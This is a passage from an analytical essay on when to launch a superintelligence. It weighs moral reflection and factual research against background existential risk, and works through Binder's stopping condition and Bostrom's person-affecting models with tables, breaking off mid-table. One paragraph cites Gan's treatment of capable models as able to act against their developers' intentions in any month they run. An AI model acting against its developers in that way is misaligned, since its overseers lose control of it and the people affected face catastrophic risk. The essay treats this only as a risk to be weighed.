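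Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask under which moral theories an imperfect future could still achieve much of the possible value. If value rises in proportion to resources, an ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a society that settled everywhere would need to put most of its resources to very nearly the best use to achieve most of that value.

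A theory that puts an upper limit on the good humanity can add may still be hard to satisfy, even though people could approach that limit with a fraction of the resources. Suppose the theory adds up good and bad things separately, each with its own limit. A universe of 10²² flourishing star systems would then be at the limit for good, but a single star system's worth of misery could cancel half of that good.

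If a low upper limit on value applied to the balance of good over bad, a future with serious flaws could still be nearly as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible because, when the amounts of good and bad are enormous, shifting a tiny fraction from bad to good could turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

The survey covers only theories that can rank any two futures and put consistent numbers on them. Many people would say that a world of contemplative monks and a world of explorers are both good and neither is better. On such a view, it may make no sense to ask what percentage of the attainable value each world achieves, and then the argument for a large gain from choosing between them wouldn't apply.

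### The long reflection

In *The precipice*, Ord proposes three phases for humanity. Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then hold the **long reflection**, a period for working out what future to aim for, and only afterwards work to achieve its potential.

The long reflection is meant to settle, at least in outline, what kind of future would be best. The best future might involve perfecting human biology or letting people take on a great variety of new forms. Starting down either path too soon could close off the other. Ord wants people to be confident of the broad shape of their goal before each step they can't take back, even if they haven't fully answered every moral question.

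Security comes first because long deliberation is dangerous without it. At an existential risk of 1% per century, a thousand years of reflection would have nearly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that rate, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. Ord calculates that if the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

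A developer's decision about whether to launch a superintelligence would probably come well before humanity reached existential security. Deliberation before launch would then be shorter and riskier than the long reflection Ord describes, and might cover only the questions that the launch would settle permanently. Hanson has criticised the long reflection, largely because enforcing it might require global control.

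MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and many possible futures would remain open. Reaching it is a more modest goal than finding the right answer to every moral question, and a group could in principle launch a system whose only aim is to maintain it. In the two-aims example, this would add a third choice that keeps the other two available.

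### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill question whether more moral reflection would bring people into agreement. They use the comparison of two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions. The two are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom matter, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology allows people to pursue their ultimate goals directly, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about achievement may want very different worlds.

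Some existing agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed it to stop. Its president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If nobody had a reason to conform, people's views might diverge again.

The walking comparison depends on people reflecting in more or less random directions. If there are moral truths and good arguments tend to lead towards them, the views of people who reflect would tend to converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that shared beliefs are more likely in that case, but they doubt that people would act on them. Most people might find the truth alien, and someone who dislikes an argument's likely conclusion can stop listening.

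Lasting disagreement could make waiting harmful. Suppose that after a century people split into two equal camps, one for each set of aims, and divide the universe between them. Whichever camp is right, half the resources go to the right aims and half to the wrong ones, so the launch value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Launching with the first set at the start would have given 0.64.

Compromise might do much better than this if the camps want different things. One camp might want a peaceful, prosperous society in the Milky Way, and the other as many happy minds as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If such a deal secured 0.95 whichever camp was right, it would beat the 90% accurate study, and finding out who was right would add at most 0.05. People might then use a delay to negotiate rather than to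 find out which camp is right.

Some pairs of camps could not make such a deal. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to trade. A camp could also try to get its way by threatening to create things the other finds horrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a mostly great future.

### Slow progress in philosophy

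Philosophers can't find out that a theory of value is wrong the way engineers find out that a bridge design is bad, by seeing the bridge fall down. Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, worries about questions that lack this kind of feedback and have enormous stakes, where one mistake anywhere in a long chain of reasoning could waste most of the possible value. His examples are exotic, such as whether we live in a simulation and could influence the larger universe that contains it. But the difficulty applies equally to the question of how much suffering a given amount of happiness can outweigh.

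If philosophy advances slowly, a century of it might not reach the 60% accuracy needed in the two-aims example, and a twenty-year pause would be even less likely to reach it. A short delay could then lose something and achieve nothing, while a longer one would have been well worth it. If reaching 70% accuracy took 10,000 years, the gain would be 0.09, and the delay would lose about two parts in a million of the resources. Existential risk over such a long wait would matter far more than the lost resources.

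Studies that are useless individually can also be useful together. One or two independent studies, each 55% accurate, would not change the developer's choice. But if three such studies all favoured the second set of aims, the odds would tip slightly towards it and the developer would switch. This possibility makes the three studies worth about 0.01 in total. Independence is hard to achieve because philosophers read the same books and train one another. Research by people from separate traditions would come closer to it.

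More deliberation can't lower the launch value in this example as long as the developer knows how reliable the deliberation is, since the developer can ignore a weak result. But an overconfident developer who mistook the 55% accurate study for a 90% accurate one would follow it and secure 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.6, which is less than the 0.64 from not studying. This mistake would be easy to make with no experiments to expose bad arguments, especially if the conclusion was fashionable or flattering to those in charge.

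Dai proposes to preserve and improve society's ability to do philosophy, partly by building AI systems whose philosophical skill keeps pace with their other abilities. Before a launch, even a modest improvement in method could improve the outcome more than many additional years of deliberation with the old method.

### If value is subjective

Williams assumes that there are moral facts that people can get wrong. He says the only way to escape his second argument is to reject such facts, because that would rule out every hidden catastrophe. If what is good for someone is just what that person now prefers, nobody needs a century of moral philosophy to discover it. Deliberation would then bring almost no moral gain for anyone launching a system with their own aims.

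People might want a superintelligence to act on what they would prefer if they were better informed and had thought carefully, since few would be happy for it to act forever on whatever they want now. On that view, people can be mistaken about their own values, and deliberation can correct those mistakes. MacAskill suggests that most talk of the correct moral view can be translated into talk of these informed and considered preferences.

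Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people cannot forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions. They have to create themselves, often here and now. One reason to take this seriously is that someone has to decide what counts as ideal conditions, including how far to trust first intuitions over a simple, tidy theory and how strange a conclusion must be before it counts as a sign that the reflection has gone wrong. Different choices could lead the same person to different values, and more reflection would not show which choices to make without some prior choice about how to reflect.

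If Carlsmith is right, people have to decide part of what the century of study was supposed to discover. Deliberation could still help them see the options and avoid contradictions, but an accuracy of 90% would make no sense for that part. A 50% chance that there is nothing moral to discover would cut the gain in the two-aims example from 0.27 to about 0.135. So even a fairly confident sceptic about moral truth has something to gain from waiting.

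If value is subjective, it also matters more whose preferences the system follows. A developer might gain nothing from further reflection and be satisfied with an early launch that most other people would consider a disaster.

### Learning facts rather than values

All of these doubts are about moral learning. People could also use the time to learn ordinary facts, which many moral disputes partly depend on. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Similarly, the right aims for a superintelligence might depend on how people fare when they can redesign their own minds, or on whether certain kinds of software can suffer. Scientists could make progress on the first question by observation, but the second is less clearly scientific because researchers do not agree on what would count as evidence of experience in a machine.

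Suppose there is an even chance that the choice between the two sets of aims depends on a fact that scientists could establish with 95% accuracy. Otherwise it depends on a moral question on which a century of study would achieve nothing. If people can tell which kind of question they face, the launch value after a century is:

0.5 × 0.955 + 0.5 × 0.64 = about 0.80

Factual research would then raise the launch value by about 0.16, even without progress in moral philosophy. It can also raise the value more than moral progress does if people already share most of their ultimate goals.

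Facts are not much use without some idea of why they matter. Williams imagines that a philosopher knows it is wrong to kill self-aware beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer knows how to design a net that spares them. Their knowledge protects dolphins only if they combine it and persuade the fishermen, or the legislators who regulate fishing. Williams doubts that modern societies are good at this kind of persuasion, given how many people and elected politicians reject well-established science.

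The gain in the two-aims example therefore depends on the accuracy of the people who decide on the launch, who may be much less accurate than the best researchers. If the decision-makers followed the 90% accurate study only half the time and otherwise launched with the first set of aims, the gain would halve to 0.135. If they never read the study, the launch value would still be 0.64.

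## How does existential risk during the wait change the best launch date?

Every year before the launch carries some background risk (h) that humanity will not survive to benefit from its study. Even a low h is far larger than the yearly loss of galaxies, and it can shorten the best wait from centuries to a few years.

### The risk of staying and the risk of leaving

Passengers on a ship that is slowly taking on water face some risk every hour they stay aboard, and a separate, one-time risk when they climb down into a lifeboat. Waiting for the sea to calm makes the climb safer but gives the ship more time to sink.

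Writers on existential risk call the danger of remaining in a vulnerable position **state risk** and the danger of getting out of it **transition risk**. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk". Background risk is a state risk, and launch risk is a transition risk.

Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make the step safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that a company that spreads the same advances over more months adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged.

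### The stopping condition

In 2021 Damon Binder worked out how long to keep waiting when background risk is the only cost of delay. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The derivation is short:

1. Binder's model counts only survival, so launch value (G) is simply the probability that the launch goes well, or 1 − p, where p is the launch risk.
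2. If h is constant, humanity has a probability of e^(−ht) of surviving until year t. At 0.1% a year, that is about 90.5% after a century.
3. A plan to launch in year t is therefore worth e^(−ht) × G.
4. As t increases, G rises at the yearly rate G′ while the chance of surviving to use it falls. The worth of the plan changes at the rate e^(−ht) × (G′ − hG).
5. Waiting longer pays as long as that rate is positive, which means as long as G′/G is greater than h.

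Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises launch value by a larger percentage than the year's chance of catastrophe. That gain is measured relative to the probability of success, not the remaining risk. Cutting launch risk from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the risk but raises the probability of success only from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%.

Binder's model leaves out lost resources. Each year of delay also shrinks the cosmic endowment by the fraction d, which reduces the worth of the plan in the same way that h does. An extended version of the condition is to launch when:

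G′/G = h + d

The term added to Binder's model rarely matters. A background risk of 0.1% a year is five million times Ord's resource loss rate.

Both better safety and better aims count toward this condition. If launch value, G, is the probability of a safe launch multiplied by the quality of the aims, the relative gains add together. A year that improves safety by 0.3% and the aims by 0.2% raises G by about 0.5%, so waiting that year is justified if the background risk is lower than that.

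### A worked example

Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and safety research cuts that risk by 10% a year, or more exactly at a continuous rate of 0.1. Both numbers are only for illustration. Launch value then rises by 0.1 × p each year, so G′/G is 0.1p ÷ (1 − p). Setting this equal to h and solving for p gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

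p = h ÷ (h + 0.1)

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, this comes to 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. Launch risk falls from 10% to 1% in 23 years, so that is the best wait. The other cases work the same way, with d in place of h in the first row:

| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Lost resources only | 177 years | 2 in a billion |
| Background risk of 0.1% | 23 years | 1% |
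| Background risk of 1% | 1 year | 9% |

If delay meant only the loss of galaxies, people should keep working for nearly two centuries to remove almost all the danger from the launch. But if waiting also carries a background existential risk of 1% a year, they should accept a launch almost as dangerous as launching today.

The best date is less important than it looks in some of these cases and more important in others. The probability of getting safely through both the wait and the launch is as follows:

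| Wait | Launch risk by then | Overall success, h = 0.1% | Overall success, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 100 years | 0.0005% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the background risk h is 0.1%, any wait between 10 and 50 years does nearly as well as the best one, and even waiting a century is slightly better than launching immediately. If h is 1%, waiting one year gains only about 0.05 percentage points over launching immediately, while waiting 50 years loses almost 30 points. Someone who waits 23 years because they believe h is 0.1% will lose about 11 points if it is really 1%.

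The level of risk at which people should stop waiting and launch does not depend on how dangerous the system is at the start. With a background risk of 0.1%, they should launch once the system's risk falls to 1%, whether it starts at 10% or 50%. Reaching 1% would take 23 years from 10% and 39 years from 50%.

If the background risk stays constant, a catastrophe will eventually happen, so waiting forever is never the best plan. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Launching a very dangerous system would then be better than never launching one, though worse than launching after more safety work.

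### A century of study at different levels of risk

In the earlier example with two possible sets of aims, a century of accurate study raised launch value from 0.64 to 0.91. Humanity must survive the century to benefit, so the study is worth having only if 0.91 × e^(−100h) exceeds 0.64, where h is the annual background risk. This holds if h is below about 0.35%.

Less accurate studies are worth doing only at lower levels of background risk. The limit is about 0.19% a year for a study with 75% accuracy and about 0.014% for one with 61%. Finishing sooner raises the limit a great deal. If researchers could finish the 90% accurate study in 20 years, it would be worth doing at any background risk below about 1.8% a year.

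This comparison also shows a weakness in checking Binder's condition one year at a time. If the study produces nothing useful until it ends, launch value does not rise in the first 99 years. A decision-maker who asked each year whether the past year of waiting had been worthwhile would stop after the first year, even if the background risk were low enough to make the whole century worthwhile. When learning comes in bursts, people have to compare whole plans with different launch dates.

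### Estimates of background risk

Nobody can measure h directly. The estimate with the most data behind it covers only natural dangers, such as large volcanic eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put this natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the long-run record of natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive (cited in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). Humans have survived natural dangers for a very long time, so the rate cannot plausibly be much higher.

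That record contains little information about dangers people have created recently. A nuclear war between superpowers has been possible since about 1949. Humanity would have had a 93% chance of surviving until now if the existential risk since then had been 0.1% a year, and a 46% chance if it had been 1%. Survival is only twice as likely at the lower rate, so the fact that we survived is weak evidence for that rate over the higher one.

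Most figures for total risk are judgements. In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year when weighing the welfare of future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk in their simulation to match Stern's number, so their use of it does not confirm it.

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, with unaligned AI contributing one in ten. Removing the AI part leaves about 7%, or 0.08% a year. Ord reached these figures by weighing the evidence for each danger. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, or about 0.23% a year. That figure includes AI, so using it for background risk counts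 part of the launch risk twice.

These rates give a wide range of best waits in the worked example:

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes only | Long-run survival record | Below 0.00012% | At least 91 years |
| Ord in 2020, without AI | One author's judgement | 0.08% | 26 years |
| Stern in 2007 | Assumption for economic analysis | 0.1% | 23 years |
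| Oxford conference in 2008, with AI | Median of participants' judgements | 0.23% | 15 years |

The agreement among the last three rows is not very reassuring, because all three rest largely on opinion and none describes a world where systems just short of superintelligence are widely used.

Uncertainty about h generally favours a shorter wait than people might expect. Suppose background risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. The best wait is 46 years at the lower rate and 1 year at the higher rate, but when either is equally likely it is about eight years, well below the midpoint of about 23. This is because each extra year of waiting does a lot of damage if the true rate is 1%, while stopping early gives up only a small improvement in safety if it is 0.01%.

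### Dangerous tools before the launch

By the time a developer could launch a superintelligence, the world would already have very capable AI. Bostrom worries that specialised systems could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, fill the sky with autonomous drones or raise the stakes between states enough to start a major war. He thinks near-superintelligent tools might also bring medical breakthroughs, but medicines need trials and take years to reach most people, so a sudden change in the world's death rate would more likely be a rise than a fall.

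If background risk is going to rise, the best launch date may be much earlier. Suppose background risk, h, is 0.1% a year for the next five years and then jumps to 1% as these tools spread. Launch risk would have fallen to about 6% by then, and another year of safety work would raise launch value by roughly 0.65%. That gain is enough to justify waiting when h is 0.1% but not when it is 1%, so the best wait falls from 23 years to five.

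AI systems already in use can be part of the background risk. Gan treats a capable model as able to act against its developers' intentions in any month it is running. A developer that pauses before launching its most advanced system still faces this risk from the weaker systems it continues to sell.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would create an 11% chance of catastrophe, more than 100 times Stern's figure for all causes. With background risk that high, waiting in the worked example would be worthwhile only while launch risk was above about 55%. The cap is a proposed limit, not an estimate of the danger, but it shows how badly an estimate from before advanced AI could mislead someone choosing a launch date.

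Shutting down the most dangerous systems during a pause would reduce this part of the risk, and some tools could make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of better detection of new diseases and faster vaccines. A developer therefore needs to know how people will use existing AI during the wait. A pause covering only the final launch could leave most of the danger in place.

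No one knows how much of the total danger comes from running systems and how much comes from taking the next step in capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes an even split and places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the climb to the most capable systems. If these assumptions are right, a pause late in development adds more danger per month than an early one.

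### When safety progress slows

The worked example assumes that research removes the same fraction of the remaining launch risk every year. At a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait is longest, about 38 years, when launch risk falls by around 2.5% a year. If it falls much faster, the best wait is shorter because the system becomes safe enough sooner. If it falls by less than 0.9% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because the reduction in launch risk never outweighs the danger of waiting.

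Bostrom expects progress to come in bursts. He thinks researchers will progress very rapidly for some weeks or months once they have the actual system to work on, and continue fairly fast for about a year. Progress would then slow for several years as the easy problems ran out, and eventually become very slow.

A simple version of this pattern changes the best wait a great deal. Suppose researchers halve a 10% launch risk in the first year and then reduce it by only 2% a year. The best wait is then about three and a half years at a background risk of 0.1%, and one year at 1%. It depends less on background risk than before because the first year's gains are large enough to justify waiting at either level, while later gains are too small to justify waiting much longer.

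Bostrom concludes that a pause is most useful just after the system becomes available, but the danger from running advanced systems may also be greatest then. Gan finds the same conflict in the timing of safety research. Later research may be more productive because researchers will have better models to study and to help them, but postponing it leaves everyone unprotected until then.

Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk. His calculations start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that moving rapidly from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve that risk every 2.9 months. If launch risk in the worked example fell that fast, the best wait at a background risk of 0.1% would be only two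 years, and the launch would carry a risk of about 0.03%.

At the assumed rate of 10% a year, halving the risk takes about seven years. Gan's rate is almost 30 times faster, but the comparison is rough because Gan calculates monthly hazards rather than the risk of a single launch. Neither rate is based on measurements.

In one plan in Gan's model, a company spends an initial period entirely on safety and then follows its original development schedule. Computing power grows during the delay, so the company can follow that schedule with a smaller share of it and have more left for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, one version of the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. If the research is less productive than that, the company cannot keep both its promised limit on danger and its promised limit on delay.

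### If danger continues after a successful launch

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch brings permanent safety. This kind of assumption rests on a hope, shared by many people who think existential risk is high today, that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad questions this view, known as the time of perils hypothesis, arguing that if technology created the present danger, more powerful technology might well make the future even more dangerous.

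Thorstad's objection concerns the value of reducing existential risk in general. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this one gains far less than the astronomical figures suggest. Even if the high risk lasts only two centuries, the value of reducing it depends heavily on the risk afterwards. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.1% per century, but only 1.6 if it is 1%.

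Persistent danger also makes launching less attractive. Let h₁ be the yearly risk after a successful launch, and suppose that a year of civilisation is worth the same before and after. A success then brings an average of 1/h₁ more years. Another year of waiting adds one year before the launch, raises the expected years afterwards by G′/h₁ and puts hG/h₁ of them at risk. Waiting pays as long as:

G′ + h₁ > hG

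At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait grows from 23 years to 30 if a successful launch only halves that risk, and to 46 if it removes just a tenth. If a successful launch would not reduce the risk at all, no dangerous launch is worth making for the sake of survival.

The correction is much smaller if the launch also makes life better. If each year after the launch were worth ten years before it, halving the yearly risk would give a best wait of about 24 years, almost the same as in Binder's model. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who want a superintelligence mainly for protection.

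Thorstad deliberately leaves out one argument for the time of perils hypothesis, which is that AI itself could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage existential risk. He makes it harder to assume on other grounds that a successful launch would bring safety, but because of this omission he hasn't refuted that assumption.

In a passage quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, Carl Shulman argues that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, for reasons that do not depend on a singleton. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, while cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the resulting winter, and local production would let industry regrow after a disruption. These defences seem more convincing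 against accidents and plagues than against a hostile intelligence that could look for ways around them.

An irreversible launch could even make a later danger permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI system that manages the economy well, but people locked in its values before they discovered that rising consumption increased existential risk. After years in which its launch looked like a success, the system might underrate that risk and fail to reduce it.

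### Economic growth and the danger of standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries a certain risk per year. Faster progress means fewer years at each level, so it reduces the total risk on the way to a safer future. If no safer level exists, a catastrophe is certain no matter how fast technology progresses.

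Stopping altogether would be the worst choice in this model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous advances in biotechnology again. If such disasters kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in existential catastrophe.

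They also give an economic reason to expect a safer future. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk could then follow what economists call a **Kuznets curve**, rising and later falling, as pollution sometimes has in developing countries.

In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's existential risk at 0.1% a year and let it rise for about another 25 years before it falls. Humanity then has roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump equivalent to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk at slightly more than 0.1% a year. In Binder's condition, an earlier launch brings the same reduction in risk.

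Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument for treating consumption as the main source of danger. Most people who worry about existential risk are more concerned about technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Safety spending also does not always help. The technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it, and Ord, among others, considers the research a bad idea for that reason. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version makes technology the source of danger, and they believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism.

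Rivalry between countries is a harder problem for the Kuznets curve. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the early draft, points out that even rich countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. They also acknowledge that speed has no clear effect on risk when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, developing the same technologies faster does not change the overall risk.

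Their result applies only to speeding up *all* technology together, which is its most important limit for choosing a launch date. Delaying a superintelligence while medicine, disease detection and safety research continue is a different policy from stopping progress. In one of their examples, safety tools improve at a fixed rate over time, however fast other technology advances. Humanity has some chance of surviving without the speed-up, but speeding up the dangerous technology makes a catastrophe certain. Launch safety could well work like this if researchers need a certain number of years to understand a system, no matter how quickly other people make it more powerful.

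In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it doesn't show that one exceptionally dangerous launch should happen sooner.

### Security before reflection

Ord puts existential security before the long reflection, because a long reflection in a dangerous world would probably end in disaster. But superintelligence is one of the main hopes for reaching security. Bostrom thinks that a system that worked well could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If nothing else can make the world safe, humanity must launch a superintelligence before it is secure, so it cannot follow both Ord's advice to reach security before reflecting and the advice to reflect before launching.

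The circle is complete only if security is all or nothing. In the two-aims example, launching at once is worth 0.64. A century of study followed by a launch is worth 0.82 at a background risk of 0.1% a year, but only 0.33 at 1% a year. A good deal of reflection could therefore be worthwhile in a moderately safe world, even one far too dangerous for a very long reflection, which might take thousands of years.

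The argument that humanity must eventually gamble on superintelligence also fails if ordinary measures can keep lowering the background risk far enough. In Ord's example of a steadily shrinking risk, the total over all future time is less than 10%. If survival were the only goal, never launching a superintelligence would then be better than launching one with a 20% launch risk.

Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or better institutions could reduce risk by the enormous factor needed for a future lasting millions of years. Surviving a century of deliberation requires a much smaller reduction. Cutting background risk from 1% a year to 0.1%, perhaps by controlling engineered viruses and the most dangerous existing AI systems, would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37% to 90%.

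## What changes if people alive today count for more than future people?

A superintelligence might reduce the 170,000 deaths each day, which add up to 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of humanity. On the person-affecting view, these deaths replace lost galaxies as the main harm of delay. The death rate is nearly 40 million times Ord's rate of resource loss and about eight times Stern's figure for extinction risk. Waiting 50 years would barely reduce the cosmic endowment, but a great many people alive today would die in that time.

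### Speed against safety

Bostrom considered this view in 2003, in the same paper where he argued that standard utilitarians should put safety first. He first assumed that nobody then alive would live long enough to use the resources of space. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He judged this loss similar in scale to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who counted only existing people might reasonably work on any of these problems.

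The comparison changes if some people alive today might survive into an age of space settlement. Technological forecasts fail so often that Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. Those people could gain billions of years of life with greatly expanded minds, and even a 1% chance of that is enormously valuable unless extra years and abilities soon stop adding much. Extra money does stop adding much, and Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means, but he saw no reason to assume the same about health and mental powers.

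People get this benefit only if they are alive when it arrives, so it isn't enough for humanity to survive. A utilitarian who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom didn't settle how these risks compare in 2003, but he tried to calculate it in 2026.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching at once with never launching. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

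If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once beats never launching if the risk is below:

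1 − q₀m₁ ÷ (q₁m₀)

The 97% limit depends mostly on the assumption about ageing. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. It would be 67% if those lives were also twice as good as present ones, and 93% if they were ten times as good.

The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten received it and the rest lived out their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77%. If one person in a hundred received it, the limit would be 25%. The model also excludes outcomes worse than death, since both quality weights are positive. Some readers of the paper worried about people living for centuries under owners who control them completely, an outcome that a longer life makes worse.

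Bostrom says in a note that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. One reader used this to construct a very unpleasant equivalent, in which someone kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. The arithmetic is the same, and the certain version is arguably less bad because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to proceed, even if the outcomes match. He added that it would be highly misleading to take the model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it shows only when life expectancy goes up.

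### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the option most people would want, which is to make the system safer and launch it later. Bostrom's next model lets launch risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Its best launch date follows from comparing what a little more waiting gains and loses:

1. If risk falls at a continuous rate k, a year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about kp, where p is the current launch risk.
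2. People also live an ordinary year while they wait, which is worth m₁, or one part in 1,400, of the prize.
3. A fraction m₀ of people die during the year and lose the prize they would have had with probability 1 − p.
4. Waiting stops being worthwhile when kp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), which gives p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k).

This is close to Binder's condition, with ordinary mortality replacing existential risk. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5%. If research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, k is about 0.105, and people should launch once the launch risk falls to 18.6%. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and almost the same rate of progress, they should wait until the launch risk falls to 1%.

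Some of the resulting delays are as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

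(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31, but its own formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.)

How long people would live after a successful launch matters much less here than in the choice between launching now and never launching. If they could live for a billion years instead of 1,400, the risk at which they should launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the possible gain in lifespan is large, the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it, because people lose all of it if the launch fails or if they die beforehand.

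The 2.5% death rate matters much more, and it is too high. It matches the average number of years people have left, but only about 0.8% of people now die each year because most of the world's population is fairly young. Using 0.8% in the same formula lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly a decade. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens long waits somewhat, but Bostrom's short delays still look too short on his own assumptions about the benefits of superintelligence.

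Deliberation about aims also has a tighter deadline. In the earlier example with two sets of aims, accurate study raised the value of launching from 0.64 to 0.91. On the person-affecting view, the study is worth doing only if at least 70% of the people alive when it starts are still alive when it ends. That limits it to about 14 years at Bostrom's death rate and at most 44 years at the present rate. Existing people may also have less at stake in the choice of aims, since many would be content with a long, healthy life whatever happened in distant galaxies.

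### Impatience, better lives and caution

People often care less about benefits that are further away. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years now, less than twice the 18 that an ordinary remaining life is worth. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom therefore finds that discounting makes the best delay longer.

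If life is twice as good after the launch, the limit rises back to 72% and the delay gets shorter. If the gap in quality is large enough, impatience shortens the delay instead of lengthening it, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, which suggests that they value the next ten years more than ten years added to the end of a very long life. He represents this with a standard formula in which each extra year of healthy life counts for a bit less than the one before. The table adds these changes one at a time:

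| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
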